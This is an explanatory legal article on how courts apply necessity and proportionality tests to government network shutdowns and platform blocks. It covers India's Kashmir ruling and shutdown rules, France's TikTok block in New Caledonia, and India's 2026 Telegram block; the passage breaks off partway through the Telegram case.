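# Necessity and proportionality tests for ordering network shutdowns

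## What a network shutdown is and how a proportionality test works

A network shutdown is a deliberate cut in people's access to the internet or phone networks, ordered by or on behalf of a government. Governments have imposed shutdowns during riots, elections, wars and school exams, in areas ranging from a neighbourhood to a whole country. When someone challenges a shutdown in court, judges often apply the proportionality test, a series of questions that courts in many countries use to decide whether a government may limit a basic right.

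### Kinds of shutdown and how common they are

A blanket shutdown stops all internet traffic in an area, so hospitals lose their connection along with rioters. A platform block makes one service, such as TikTok or Telegram, unreachable and leaves the rest of the internet working. Throttling slows a connection until most uses of it fail, for example by limiting phones to 2G, an old mobile standard that can barely carry pictures. Togo used both blocking and throttling in 2025, after protests against a new constitution. According to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly report by the digital rights group Access Now, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, some for as long as three months, and throttled the internet from 9 am to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September.

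In practice, the kinds of shutdown overlap. Many orders cut only mobile data. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), notes that where most people go online by phone and only the rich can afford broadband, such an order may leave the majority without internet access.

Access Now and its partners in the #KeepItOn coalition documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. Of the total, 125 occurred during armed conflict, 64 during protests and political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during exams, with some overlap. Platform blocks grew faster than the total, from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, describes shutdowns as once rare but now routine at politically sensitive moments.

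The totals are less precise than they look. The coalition adds old cases as it learns of them. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025) gave the first count for 2024 as 296, eight below the present figure, and the rise from 304 to 313 is only slightly larger than that correction. The totals also depend on counting rules. Access Now enters one shutdown per exam period, so Iraq's six entries for 2025 represent 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam shutdowns for the same year, while Access Now lists 11. Access Now also includes missile strikes on power grids and attacks by hackers, which no domestic court will ever review as an official's order, so a proportionality test can apply to fewer cases than the headline number.

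In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less, and the longest national one lasted 102 days. Platform blocks that survive their first weeks tend to stay in place. The blocks of content and services still active at the end of 2025 had a median age of more than 900 days. This complicates any ranking of measures from harsh to mild, because a platform block affects far fewer uses of the internet than a blanket shutdown but may last for years.

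### What the Covenant permits

The usual starting point in international law is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Article 19(2) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, including on the internet. Article 19(3) allows restrictions on that freedom under conditions that the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A law must provide for the restriction. The restriction may only serve to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. It must also pass strict tests of necessity and proportionality. The Committee adds that restrictions must remain the exception and may not put the right itself in jeopardy.

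Article 4 allows broader restrictions. In an officially proclaimed public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation", a state may derogate, meaning that it temporarily suspends some of its obligations. It cannot suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom of thought and religion (*Article 4.1 and 4.2, ICCPR*). Freedom of expression is not among these protected rights, so a government can in principle suspend Article 19(2), though the Committee holds that it can never suspend the freedom to hold an opinion.

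The grounds for derogation are still narrow. Under the Committee's guidance on emergencies, which the Carter Center reproduces in its collection of election standards, not every disturbance or catastrophe qualifies, and even in an armed conflict a state may derogate only to the extent that the conflict threatens the nation's life. The Siracusa Principles, a set of expert guidelines that the Carter Center also quotes, require a danger that affects the whole population and all or part of the territory, and that threatens people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Cheating in a school exam falls far short of this standard, and most riots do not meet it either. A state that derogates must tell the other parties at once through the UN Secretary-General, as the Committee's 1981 comment in *General Comments and Recommendations*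 notes.

The necessity requirement still applies under derogation. Article 4 allows only measures "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", so a government that has proclaimed an emergency must explain why it needed the shutdown and why the shutdown had to cover that area and last that long.

### The steps of the test

Courts word the test differently, but the steps come in much the same order: legality, legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing. A measure that fails any step is unlawful. According to OHCHR, the state must prove that a restriction meets every condition in Article 19(3) of the Covenant. The challenger only has to show that the measure restricts a right, which is usually easy in the case of a shutdown.

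Legality requires that a restriction rest on a clear, public law that gives the official ordering it the power to do so. The law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not leave officials with unlimited discretion. The state has to name the law and show that it covers the order. Many governments fail to do this, often giving no legal basis for a shutdown at all. OHCHR also doubts that a statute is precise enough if it merely mentions public order or national security without setting out the circumstances in which an official may order a shutdown.

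The state must then name its aim and show that it is legitimate. Preventing violence is clearly legitimate, but in the Committee's view silencing supporters of multi-party democracy never is, however the government describes it. Courts can find this step hard to enforce because a government that wants to hide a crackdown will claim to be preventing violence.

Suitability requires that the measure help to achieve its stated aim. The state has to show a rational connection between the two, and in the German version of the test even a marginal contribution is enough. Under that standard, a shutdown during exams is suitable if it stops some cheating. The Internet Society objects that students also cheat by ordinary phone call, with hidden earpieces, and over Bluetooth, but this matters more later, when a court asks how much the shutdown achieved.

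At the necessity step, the state must show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its aim. Courts disagree about what counts as achieving the aim, and most of the legal argument about shutdowns depends on that question.

In the last step, balancing, the court weighs the gain from the measure against the harm to rights, and the state has to show that the gain justifies the harm. To explain why the earlier steps cannot replace this one, Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, gave the example of a law that lets police shoot a person dead when nothing else will protect a piece of property. The law passes the earlier steps because its aim is lawful, the shooting protects the property and no milder means exists. A court can take into account that a life is worth more than property only at the balancing step.

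### Three versions of the necessity step

Suppose messages on one popular app are inciting attacks on a minority in a city. A blanket shutdown would stop 90% of these messages. Blocking only that app would stop 70%, because some senders would move to other services. Is the shutdown necessary?

The German version of the step requires the court to look for a milder and equally effective measure. The platform block is milder but less effective (70 against 90), so the shutdown passes this step and the dispute moves to balancing. In *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors*, the Indian Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on the Kashmir shutdown, Ramana describes this as typical of the German approach, in which the milder measure usually works less well and so the last step decides most cases.

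Canada's version comes from *R v Oakes*, a 1986 judgment of its Supreme Court. The aim must be important enough to justify overriding a right, whereas the German test accepts any legitimate aim. The measure should then impair the right "as little as possible". On Ramana's reading, this wording drops the requirement that the alternative be equally effective, so the shutdown fails because the platform block impairs the right less. By the same reasoning, the platform block would also fail, because removing twenty accounts would impair the right even less, though it might stop only 10% of the messages. The test therefore needs some minimum level of effectiveness, which the *Oakes* formula does not state.

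Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, sees less difference between the two formulas. He groups both under what he calls the strict interpretation of necessity, which he thinks goes wrong in two opposite ways. It can be too strong, because an inventive judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure, and hardly any law would survive. It can also become too weak, because courts that want to avoid this result tend to defer to the government or shift the burden of proof. Some Israeli judges have required the challenger to point to a specific and clear alternative that would achieve the purpose with significantly less harm. In the invented case, residents with no internet connection would have to prove how well a platform block would have worked.

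The necessity step can also be too weak, because almost no alternative is exactly as effective as the measure a government chose. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court accepted that a separation barrier was necessary on its planned route, since other routes gave Israelis somewhat less security, and it ruled against the route only at the balancing step. German judges have applied the test more loosely than their own formula requires. They struck down a ban on selling puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate, reasoning that a label would protect buyers equally well. Bilchitz points out that a ban would prevent more mistakes than a label, because some people do not read labels. A court that applied the test this loosely might well treat an alternative that is 70% effective as close enough to a measure that is 90% effective.

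His own middle version has four steps. First, the court lists all the feasible alternatives and states what it counts as feasible. Second, it keeps those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from a 2009 Canadian judgment. Third, it compares how the government's measure and the remaining alternatives affect rights, accepting that the comparison will be approximate. Fourth, it judges whether the government's measure is the best option, considering both effectiveness and harm.

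In the invented case, the list of alternatives might include the platform block, removing twenty accounts, throttling, and putting extra police in the threatened streets. Removing the accounts can be ruled out because stopping 10% of inciting messages is hardly substantial. The platform block stays on the list. It would still let people call an ambulance over the internet, pay for food and read the news, all of which a blanket shutdown would prevent. The court must then decide whether stopping a further 20 percentage points of inciting messages justifies that added harm. It probably does not, but a judge who believed that the remaining messages would set off a massacre could reasonably decide otherwise. Real governments seldom have figures like the 90% and 70% in this example.

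Both sides bring evidence under this version. Bilchitz rejects any general presumption in the government's favour, but where the evidence is finely balanced, he would let a court give weight to the party that knows more. Often the government will know more about the security threat and the challenger will know more about the harm to rights.

Grimm has criticised this kind of reasoning in the Canadian courts. He argues that when judges weigh values at the necessity step, unchecked considerations enter the analysis and the outcome becomes harder to predict. Bilchitz replies that the weighing at this step is narrower than the final one, because the court only compares measures that serve the same aim and does not yet ask whether the aim justifies the harm. This seems right, but in a shutdown case the two questions will often depend on the same evidence. India's Supreme Court has adopted the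 German steps, moderated by Bilchitz's version of necessity.

### Four positions on shutdowns

Courts, governments and UN bodies take four positions on when a shutdown is lawful. The Indian Supreme Court treats a shutdown like other restrictions on speech, so even a complete one can be lawful if it passes the proportionality test. OHCHR holds that a blanket shutdown "can never be justified" and that even a targeted one is acceptable only as a last resort, in the most exceptional circumstances. Governments defending their shutdowns have argued that the decision belongs with the security authorities, who know the threat better than judges do. Other courts first ask whether the official had the power to order the shutdown, and if not, they do not need to apply the proportionality test.

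## The Kashmir ruling and the rules India built on it

The view that a network shutdown is lawful if it is temporary, published and proportionate comes from *Anuradha Bhasin*, the Indian Supreme Court's ruling on the 2019 shutdown in Kashmir. Justice N. V. Ramana wrote the judgment for a three-judge bench, which ruled on 10 January 2020. By then the Kashmir valley had gone without normal internet access for more than five months. The Court set strict conditions for future shutdowns but did not order the government to end this one.

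### The cut and the case

On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut mobile, landline and internet services in the Kashmir valley, then part of the Indian state of Jammu and Kashmir. The next day the President of India issued an order that applied the whole Constitution to the state, as part of ending its special status under Article 370. Local magistrates restricted gatherings and movement the same day, using Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power to prevent disorder.

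Anuradha Bhasin was executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, a daily with editions in Jammu and Srinagar. She could not distribute the Srinagar edition on 5 August, and it did not appear from 6 August to 11 October. On 10 August she petitioned the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the Constitution, which lets people go straight to that court over a violation of their fundamental rights. She asked the judges to quash the orders behind the shutdown and restore all communications. Ghulam Nabi Azad, a former chief minister of the state, filed a similar petition. In September a different bench told the state to restore normal communications, if need be selectively and with health care first, but made this subject to national security.

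Neither petitioner had seen the orders they were challenging. When the Court asked for them in October, the government claimed privilege, a legal right to withhold documents. It later dropped the claim but produced only samples, explaining that officials were withdrawing and changing orders from day to day. The Court received eight orders on the communications shutdown. Inspectors General of Police had issued four, and the state's home department had issued the other four to confirm them.

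So little was in writing that the parties disagreed even about where the internet had been off. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, appearing for the state, told the Court that Jammu and Ladakh had never lost it. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, citing the government's own affidavit, report in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (2020) that both regions had lost it and that only their landlines had kept working. The two are lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, and represented one of the parties in the case.

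### What the Court held

In paragraphs 15 and 16, Ramana gives two reasons why the government had to produce its orders. Free speech under the Indian Constitution includes a right to information, and a democracy may not make law in secret. A government that wants to withhold an order must claim a specific privilege in a sworn statement, and the court decides whether the claim outweighs the challenger's interest (paragraph 17). Ramana also rejects the excuse that there were too many orders to produce (paragraph 18). The Court reasoned that people need to see an order before they can challenge it (paragraphs 96 and 97). Officials had ordered the shutdown under the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017), which did not require publication. The Court therefore read into the rules a duty to make every suspension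 order freely available.

In paragraphs 26 and 27, the Court brought the internet under two existing rights, freedom of speech and the freedom to carry on a trade or business. In paragraph 28, it expressed no view on whether there is a right to internet access, because none of the lawyers had argued for one. This omission matters little for shutdowns. A right to access might oblige the government to build networks or subsidise connections, but people whose connection the government has cut only need protection against interference. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta wanted the Court to leave room for the wider right, but they also point out that Kashmir required no new infrastructure.

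The petitioners also argued that a power to restrict speech can never be a power to prohibit it entirely. The power comes from Article 19(2) of the Indian Constitution, which allows "reasonable restrictions" on speech for purposes such as state security and public order. (Article 19(2) of the Covenant grants the right to free expression.) The Court rejected the argument in paragraph 32, citing earlier judgments that upheld complete prohibitions. Several of those cases involved businesses, including a cotton traders' association, a saw mill and a drug company. Someone barred from running a saw mill can still take up another trade, but a blanket shutdown leaves people with no way to speak online. The Court did not give enough argument for extending the business cases to speech.

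Under paragraph 33 of the ruling, the government must justify a complete prohibition and explain why lesser alternatives would be inadequate. Paragraph 70 places this duty on the officials who order a shutdown. Before issuing the order, they must identify a legitimate goal, look for alternatives, choose the least restrictive measure and have enough material to support the choice. The Court did not specify in paragraph 70 how effective an alternative has to be, although it had just reviewed the German and Canadian answers to that question. The paragraph therefore gives no clear answer to an official choosing between a blanket shutdown that would stop 90% of inciting messages and a platform block that would stop 70%.

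The government had told the Court that it lacked the technology to allow some internet services and block others. If judges accepted this, Ramana writes in paragraph 75, the government would have "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time. When asked, the Solicitor General said the government could not block social media alone. The Court replied in paragraph 102 that the state should at least have tried to find out whether it could. The petitioners had pointed to earlier orders that blocked only social media, in the state of Bihar and, in 2017, in Jammu and Kashmir itself, though the government said the 2017 attempt had failed.

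Under paragraph 133, an authority must meet a higher threshold to restrict a larger territory or to impose restrictions for longer. Ramana wrote this about the restrictions on movement, but paragraphs 71 and 72 apply much the same idea to restrictions in general, whose reach and length must match what the emergency requires. Paragraph 99 describes a complete suspension of telecom services as a drastic measure, which the state may consider only if it is "necessary" and "unavoidable".

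The operative directions are in paragraph 152. For network shutdowns, the main ones are these:

- The authorities must publish all suspension orders, current and future, so that people can challenge them in a High Court or another suitable forum.
- They may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Every suspension must be proportionate and last no longer than necessary.
- The review committee must look at a continuing suspension again within seven working days of its previous review.
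- The authorities must review all existing orders at once and revoke any that do not comply with the ruling.
- Where the internet is likely to stay off, they must consider at once allowing government websites, limited online banking, hospital services and other essential services.

The ruling required the authorities only to consider restoring essential services, so a hospital that stayed offline could not show a clear breach.

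### What the Court left undone

The Court spent dozens of pages on the proportionality test but did not apply it. In paragraph 102, it sent the matter back to the authorities who had ordered the shutdown and told them to issue fresh orders under the new guidelines. It did so because it did not have all the orders, it could not tell which were still in force, and the Solicitor General had warned of continuing danger. Four days after the ruling, Mukhopadhyay and Gupta report, the Jammu and Kashmir government allowed a list of approved websites at 2G speed and kept social media and virtual private networks banned. The government gradually lifted those bans, but the Court declined in May to order 4G restored, and the government was still throttling mobile data to 2G at the end of July 2020.

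The judges also did not examine the intelligence on which the government relied. On 26 November 2019 the Solicitor General offered to show them confidential documents that the petitioners could not see. Kapil Sibal, who represented Azad, replied that the Court could assume such material existed. In paragraph 135 the Court accepted this and did not ask whether the material was adequate. The exchange concerned the movement restrictions, but the government defended the shutdown with the same account of terrorism and infiltration. Sibal had also argued that even if some material existed, the state still had to balance security against people's rights, but the Court did not continue with the proportionality test.

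Bhasin also lost the part of the case about her newspaper. She argued that the restrictions together had a chilling effect on the press, deterring or preventing lawful reporting even though no order named journalists. The Court said in paragraphs 150 and 151 that she needed evidence that the restrictions had stopped others in her position from publishing, and she had supplied none. The Solicitor General said that other newspapers had continued to appear, and by then the *Kashmir Times* was printing again in Srinagar. The Court was right to ask for evidence of harm to the press as a whole, but it expected an editor to collect that evidence in a region without phones or internet, and it was far more lenient about what the government had failed to produce.

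Mukhopadhyay and Gupta argue that the Court fell below even its usual standard in security cases. In earlier disputes over preventive detention and terrorism laws, it had rarely questioned an official's assessment of a threat, but it had checked whether the official had the legal power to act and had considered the relevant material. The eight Kashmir orders raised a question of legal power. Under the 2017 Rules, only the home secretary of the Union or a state may order a suspension, except in unavoidable circumstances, when an authorised officer ranked Joint Secretary to the central government or higher may do so. The petitioners said that an Inspector General of Police had no such authorisation and could not receive it. The judges could have settled this from the text of the Rules, without reassessing the terrorist threat, but did not.

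The two lawyers also object to paragraph 130, in which Ramana cautions against "excessive utility of the proportionality doctrine" in national security matters. He does not explain why security should be different or what standard should apply instead. They argue that the Constitution already provides for extreme danger. After a formal declaration of emergency, the government can suspend the enforcement of certain rights in court, but it must then face Parliament and accept the damage to its reputation. A loose security exception gives it much of the same freedom without either consequence. The objection is strong in principle, but its practical importance is harder to judge, because the caution is a single sentence in the part of the ruling about movement restrictions, and a later court could easily limit it to that subject.

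Mukhopadhyay and Gupta cite Israel's 2004 separation barrier judgment as an example of what the Court might have done. The Israeli judges deferred to military commanders on where a barrier would be effective, but decided for themselves how much harm to local residents was too much. The Indian Court could likewise have accepted the government's account of the threat and still decided for itself whether months without internet were too great a harm to millions of people.

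The Court has a reasonable defence, much of it in the judgment. The two sides had given accounts that Ramana, in his first paragraph, calls "factually irreconcilable". Because the petitioners had come directly to the Supreme Court, no lower court had sorted out the facts. Officials were changing the orders daily, so a ruling on eight samples might have struck down orders that had already lapsed and left the current ones standing. The danger was also real. The government counted 14,038 civilian deaths in terrorist violence in the region between 1990 and 2019. Nobody had accused the officials of bad faith. In paragraph 132 the Court accepts that the state is best placed to assess a threat, but requires it to state the facts it relies on so that a court can check them. On this view, the Court did something useful by creating the conditions for a proper review and leaving that review to a court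 with better evidence.

This proved partly true. When a group of journalists challenged the 2G limit in 2020, it could attach the orders to its petition because the government now had to publish them. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta acknowledge this gain, and they expect the limits on area and duration to help future challengers.

The defence explains why the Court did not declare the whole shutdown disproportionate. It is less convincing for the eight orders the judges did have, since they could have checked whether those orders gave reasons and whether the police officers had the power to issue them. The Court lacked the other orders because the government had withheld them, and the government benefited from this even though the Court had already held in paragraph 18 that it had no valid ground for withholding them. The Court could have taken a middle course by setting a short deadline for publishing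 reasoned orders and requiring the government to restore service wherever it missed the deadline. Instead, it told the authorities to revoke any order that did not comply and left them to decide which orders those were.

### From the 2017 Rules to the 2024 Rules

Before 2017, officials shut down the internet under Section 144, and the Gujarat High Court upheld the practice in 2015. The 2017 Rules moved the decision up to the home secretaries and added a review committee. In 2020 the government amended them to limit each order to 15 days. On 22 November 2024 it replaced them with the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024), made under the Telecommunications Act of 2023.

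| Subject | 2017 Rules | Added in 2020 | 2024 Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the order | No duty | Court: publish every order | Duty to publish, no method specified |
| Length of one order | No limit | Amendment: 15 days at most | 15 days at most |
| Area and service | No requirement | Court: no wider than necessary | Order must define both |
| Alternatives | No requirement | Court: least restrictive measure | Official must consider that "any other reasonable means" would fail |
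| Order by an authorised officer | Lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours | No change | No change |
| Copy to the review committee | By the next working day | No change | Within 24 hours |
| First review | Within five working days | No change | Within five days |
| Repeat review | None | Court: within seven working days of the last review | None |
| Committee's task | Record whether the order complies with the Act | Court: also judge proportionality | Record whether the order complies with the Act |
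| Power to set the order aside | None | No change | Yes |
| Committee's members | Three senior officials | No change | No change |

The duty to publish is the clearest case of the government writing the ruling into law, but the Rules don't specify how to publish. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* contrasts this with India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires an official to post a notice on a website and on or near the land. The method matters more for a shutdown than for most orders, because people who have lost their connection cannot look up a website. PRS points out that people who hear of a shutdown beforehand can withdraw cash before mobile payments stop working.

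The Internet Freedom Foundation's *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024) quotes a Supreme Court order of February 2024 that allows the government to keep the committee's deliberations private but requires it to publish the committee's final order. The Rules issued nine months later omit this duty to publish, so an official who consults only the Rules will not find it, although the Court's order still binds the government.

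The 15-day limit applies to each order, not to the shutdown as a whole. In comments on the draft Rules, Access Now (2024) counted 44 orders that the state of Manipur used to keep up a shutdown for nearly seven months in 2023. The group argued that the Court's ban on indefinite suspension must also cover a chain of short orders, and it asked the government to forbid a new order for the same area before an independent review. The government did not adopt this proposal. The ruling could have been clearer on this point. In paragraph 140, Ramana calls repeated orders under Section 144 an abuse of power, but he does not say the same of repeated suspension orders. Fifteen days is also generous, since most orders in India last one to three days, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation.

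The most interesting addition is rule 3(4), which bars an official from suspending a service without having considered that the aim "cannot be achieved by any other reasonable means". The August 2024 draft had no such clause. Access Now had asked for one, noting that the government's draft rules on phone tapping already contained something similar. The clause puts only part of the necessity step into the Rules. It does not require the official to choose the least restrictive measure or to weigh the gain against the harm. It also does not define what counts as achieving the aim. If a platform block that stops 70% of inciting messages does not count, a blanket shutdown will satisfy the clause almost every time. Nor does the clause expressly require the official to record which alternatives he considered, although rule 3(2) requires the order to state its reasons. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension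 Rules, 2024*, an analysis by an Indian legal services group, found that orders issued in Jammu and Kashmir in early 2025 named the rule and the area precisely but still gave stock reasons such as "anti-national elements".

The rule on urgent orders has hardly changed. An authorised officer can act when the home secretary cannot, and the order lapses after 24 hours unless the home secretary confirms it. Ramana had also required the officer to explain what made the circumstances unavoidable, and the home secretary to consider the case independently (paragraphs 86 and 87). Access Now asked the government to write the requirement for an explanation into the new Rules, but the Department of Telecommunications left out both requirements.

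The Rules also do not define the "public emergency" or "public safety" interest that the Act requires for a suspension, although a parliamentary committee had asked for defining criteria in 2021. PRS Legislative Research doubts that exams qualify, but states have repeatedly treated them as grounds for suspension. In September 2024 Jharkhand cut mobile internet throughout the state for 11 hours over two days to prevent cheating in a recruitment exam.

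### The review committee

The power to set an order aside is new. Under the 2017 Rules, the committee could only record its findings, so it could not end a shutdown it found unlawful.

The new power will often come too late, because a committee has five days to meet and a shutdown of one to three days may end before it does. The Internet Freedom Foundation calls a review held after the shutdown has ended "merely an academic exercise". The old deadline was five working days, so the change helps when an order comes just before a weekend or a holiday, but not when a shutdown lasts only an afternoon.

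In paragraph 100 of its judgment, the Supreme Court told committees to check whether an order was still proportionate, but rule 5(3) of the 2024 Rules requires them to check only whether the order complies with two provisions of the Telecommunications Act. One of them allows a suspension that is "necessary or expedient", so a committee that followed the words alone could approve a shutdown that was merely convenient. The other is among the provisions under which the government made the Rules, and a careful committee could use it to bring in the clause on other reasonable means. Committees should apply the proportionality test regardless of the Rules, because the Constitution requires it. But the government already had the judgment when it made the Rules, and could easily have written the test into rule 5.

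All the members are still officials. At the national level they are the Cabinet Secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. In a state they are the Chief Secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who may not be the home secretary. The person who issued the order therefore does not review it, and the chair is the government's most senior civil servant, who could safely overrule a home secretary. But all of them serve the government that ordered the shutdown, and the Rules give the people affected no right to a hearing. The parliamentary committee of 2021 recommended adding retired judges and eminent citizens. Access Now asked for at least two members from outside the executive. The government accepted neither proposal.

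PRS Legislative Research traces this model of review by committee to a 1996 Supreme Court judgment on phone tapping, which set up committees of officials and referred to British practice at the time. Britain has since required a Judicial Commissioner to approve interception. The Indian committees still review phone tapping as well as shutdowns, and the central government alone reported issuing between 7,500 and 9,000 interception orders a month in 2014, so three of the busiest officials in the country are unlikely to have much time for each shutdown.

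The 2024 Rules omit the seven-day repeat review and provide for only one review of each order. Whether the Court's direction still applies is open to argument, because paragraph 152 imposed the repeat review "till this gap is filled" and assigned it to a committee under the 2017 Rules, which are no longer in force. The direction names two omissions, a time limit and periodic review, and the new Rules supply only the time limit. The better reading is therefore that the gap is only half filled, though a government lawyer could argue that the new Rules have filled it.

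The loss is small for a single order. If a home secretary issues a 15-day order on a Monday and the committee reviews it that Friday, a second review seven working days later would fall on the Tuesday of the third week, when the order is expiring anyway. The loss is greater when a government issues one order after another. Each new order gets its own review, but the 2024 Rules don't require the committee to consider how long people have already been offline, so it can approve the twentieth order on the same grounds as the first. Paragraph 133 implies that a shutdown should need a stronger justification in its fourth month than in its first week.

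## When a whole platform may be blocked: TikTok in New Caledonia and Telegram in India

The judges in the Kashmir case set out a proportionality test but did not apply it. Two courts have since applied such a test to platform blocks, with opposite results. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025), held that the government acted unlawfully when it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during deadly riots. In the Delhi High Court's *Telegram FZ LLC & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2026), Justice Tejas Karia upheld a block of Telegram throughout India around a medical entrance exam. The French government faced the graver danger but lost, mainly because of how it had set the length of its block.

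### TikTok in New Caledonia

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific with about 270,000 people. A 1998 agreement limited voting for its parliament to long-standing residents and their descendants. In May 2024 the French National Assembly passed a bill to widen the electoral roll, which would have changed the voting weight of the indigenous Kanak people. Riots began on 13 May. By 23 May, according to the Conseil d'État's *Association « La Quadrature du Net » et autres* (2024), six people had died and more than 170 had been hurt.

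Prime Minister Gabriel Attal decided on 14 May to block TikTok, and the block took effect the next day. The government declared a state of emergency on 15 May and lifted the block on 29 May, more than a day after the emergency had ended.

The government argued that TikTok had helped rioters to organise. *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia*, by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that challenged the block, disputes the evidence. The group writes that when the court asked for proof, the government produced only screenshots of lawful videos, many denouncing police violence. It adds that government representatives said they had picked TikTok because the rioters had the same profile as its users, meaning that they were young. La Quadrature was a party to the case, so its description of the videos may be one-sided. But the judges, who accepted that TikTok had spread incitement to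 violence, did not describe any videos in their reasoning.

The group and other applicants first asked for interim relief. Under the French urgent procedure, a judge can restore a service within days if the applicants show both urgency and a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a basic freedom. On 23 May the judge refused because the applicants had not shown urgency, so he did not rule on whether the block was legal. They had argued that such a serious breach was urgent in itself, but the judge wanted evidence of how the block affected them in particular. He also noted that every other social network, the press, television and radio still worked, and that the government had promised to lift the block as soon as the unrest ended.

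In its full ruling of 1 April 2025 (No. 494511), the Conseil d'État held that, in principle, the authorities may cut off an online service only where a statute provides for it. In exceptional circumstances they may do so without one if the block is indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events, if no milder technical means is immediately available, and if the block lasts only as long as the authorities need to find and implement one.

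The TikTok block met the first two conditions. The court accepted that the riots were exceptionally serious, that TikTok's algorithms spread incitement very fast, and that on 14 May the government had no other technical measure ready. Attal could therefore lawfully have ordered a provisional block. But he ordered a total block with no end date, to last as long as the disorder did, even if a milder measure became available. The court's example of a milder measure was disabling some of TikTok's functions, with the company's help if necessary.

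In effect, the third condition requires the government to use the pause to look for a milder measure. Attal could have blocked TikTok for three days, told officials to ask the company whether it could switch off recommendations or video uploads in the territory, and made any extension depend on the answer. On the court's reasoning, that order would probably have been lawful, even if the company had needed a week to make the change. The actual order was unlawful because it did not make the block conditional on there being no milder measure available. The court did not find that one had become available before 29 May.

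In May 2024, the government's promise to lift the block when the unrest ended helped persuade the urgent applications judge that the measure was temporary. But in April 2025, the court called the block indefinite because its duration was tied to the unrest. The two judges were answering different legal questions, but if the urgent applications judge had asked what the government was doing to find an alternative, the judge might have seen the flaw while TikTok was still offline.

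The ruling is less clear about what happens if the government finds no alternative to a block. One passage limits the block to the time needed to find and apply an alternative, while another implies that it may continue as long as no alternative is possible. A government could exploit this by searching slowly, so a court would have to check whether officials had really tried. In *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Marie Laur calls the judgment a Pyrrhic victory because it restricts how long future bans may last without preventing them.

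### Acting without a statute

Laur's larger objection, on legality, is that the court has now allowed the executive to add to the powers Parliament gave it. France's 1955 law on states of emergency, as amended in 2015, lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism. The government did not claim that TikTok had done either. It relied instead on the theory of exceptional circumstances, which the Conseil d'État developed during the First World War to let officials exceed their normal powers in a crisis. But Parliament had already considered when the executive should be able to block a service in an emergency, and had limited that power to cases involving terrorism.

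The applicants argued that this also breached the legality requirement in the Covenant and in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court answered that its well-established case law was a foreseeable enough legal basis. Laur finds this far-fetched for a doctrine that courts have rarely used since the Second World War. The events of May 2024 support her. According to La Quadrature, lawyers and journalists assumed that the government was using the 1955 law, and the applicants learned the real basis only from the government's written defence. If lawyers could not identify the power even after the government had used it, residents could hardly have foreseen its use.

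A court still reviews the act afterwards. The doctrine applies only when officials cannot deal with the crisis under the ordinary rules or the emergency law, and the judge checks every condition in full. The Conseil d'État annulled the TikTok block, so the review was more than a formality. A reserve power also has some merit, since no legislature can foresee every crisis.

But the annulment came ten months after people regained access to TikTok, and it gave the applicants little beyond a declaration and €3,000 towards each group's costs. Later review can deter a government from repeating a mistake, but legality also requires that people be able to know in advance which official may cut them off, and on what grounds. The reply would be much stronger if the urgent applications judge had been willing to examine the block in its first week.

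### Telegram in India

The Indian dispute arose from NEET UG, the national entrance exam for medical and dental courses. The National Testing Agency held the exam on 3 May 2026, cancelled it on 12 May after allegations that the paper had leaked, and scheduled a new one for 21 June. About 2.2 million candidates were due to sit it. Telegram channels with names such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET" offered them supposed copies of the new paper for a few thousand to several hundred thousand rupees.

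The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology met Telegram on 3 June and sent it a list of offending links on 9 June. Telegram told the court that it had disabled 900 of 1,300 links. On 16 June the ministry ordered internet providers and app stores to block the whole service within an hour and keep it blocked until 22 June. It also ordered Telegram to disable message editing until 30 June. After an exam, fraudsters had been replacing the attachments in old messages with the real paper to make it look as if it had been circulating beforehand.

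Telegram, which has about 150 million users in India, challenged the order at once. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court Issues Notice To Centre On Telegram's Plea* that the court gave no interim relief on 17 June. A government committee heard the company the same day, and the ministry confirmed the block on 18 June. The court dismissed the challenge on 19 June. Access returned on schedule, and Google and Apple had restored the app to their stores by 23 June, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telegram ban lifted in India after NEET re-exam, edit block stays* (2026).

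The ministry acted under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block public access to "any information" on a computer resource. It can do so only if it considers blocking "necessary or expedient" for a purpose the section lists, such as public order. Telegram argued that the section covers particular posts or channels but not a whole platform. Karia disagreed, reasoning that the Act defines information to include software and computer programmes, and that a platform is software.

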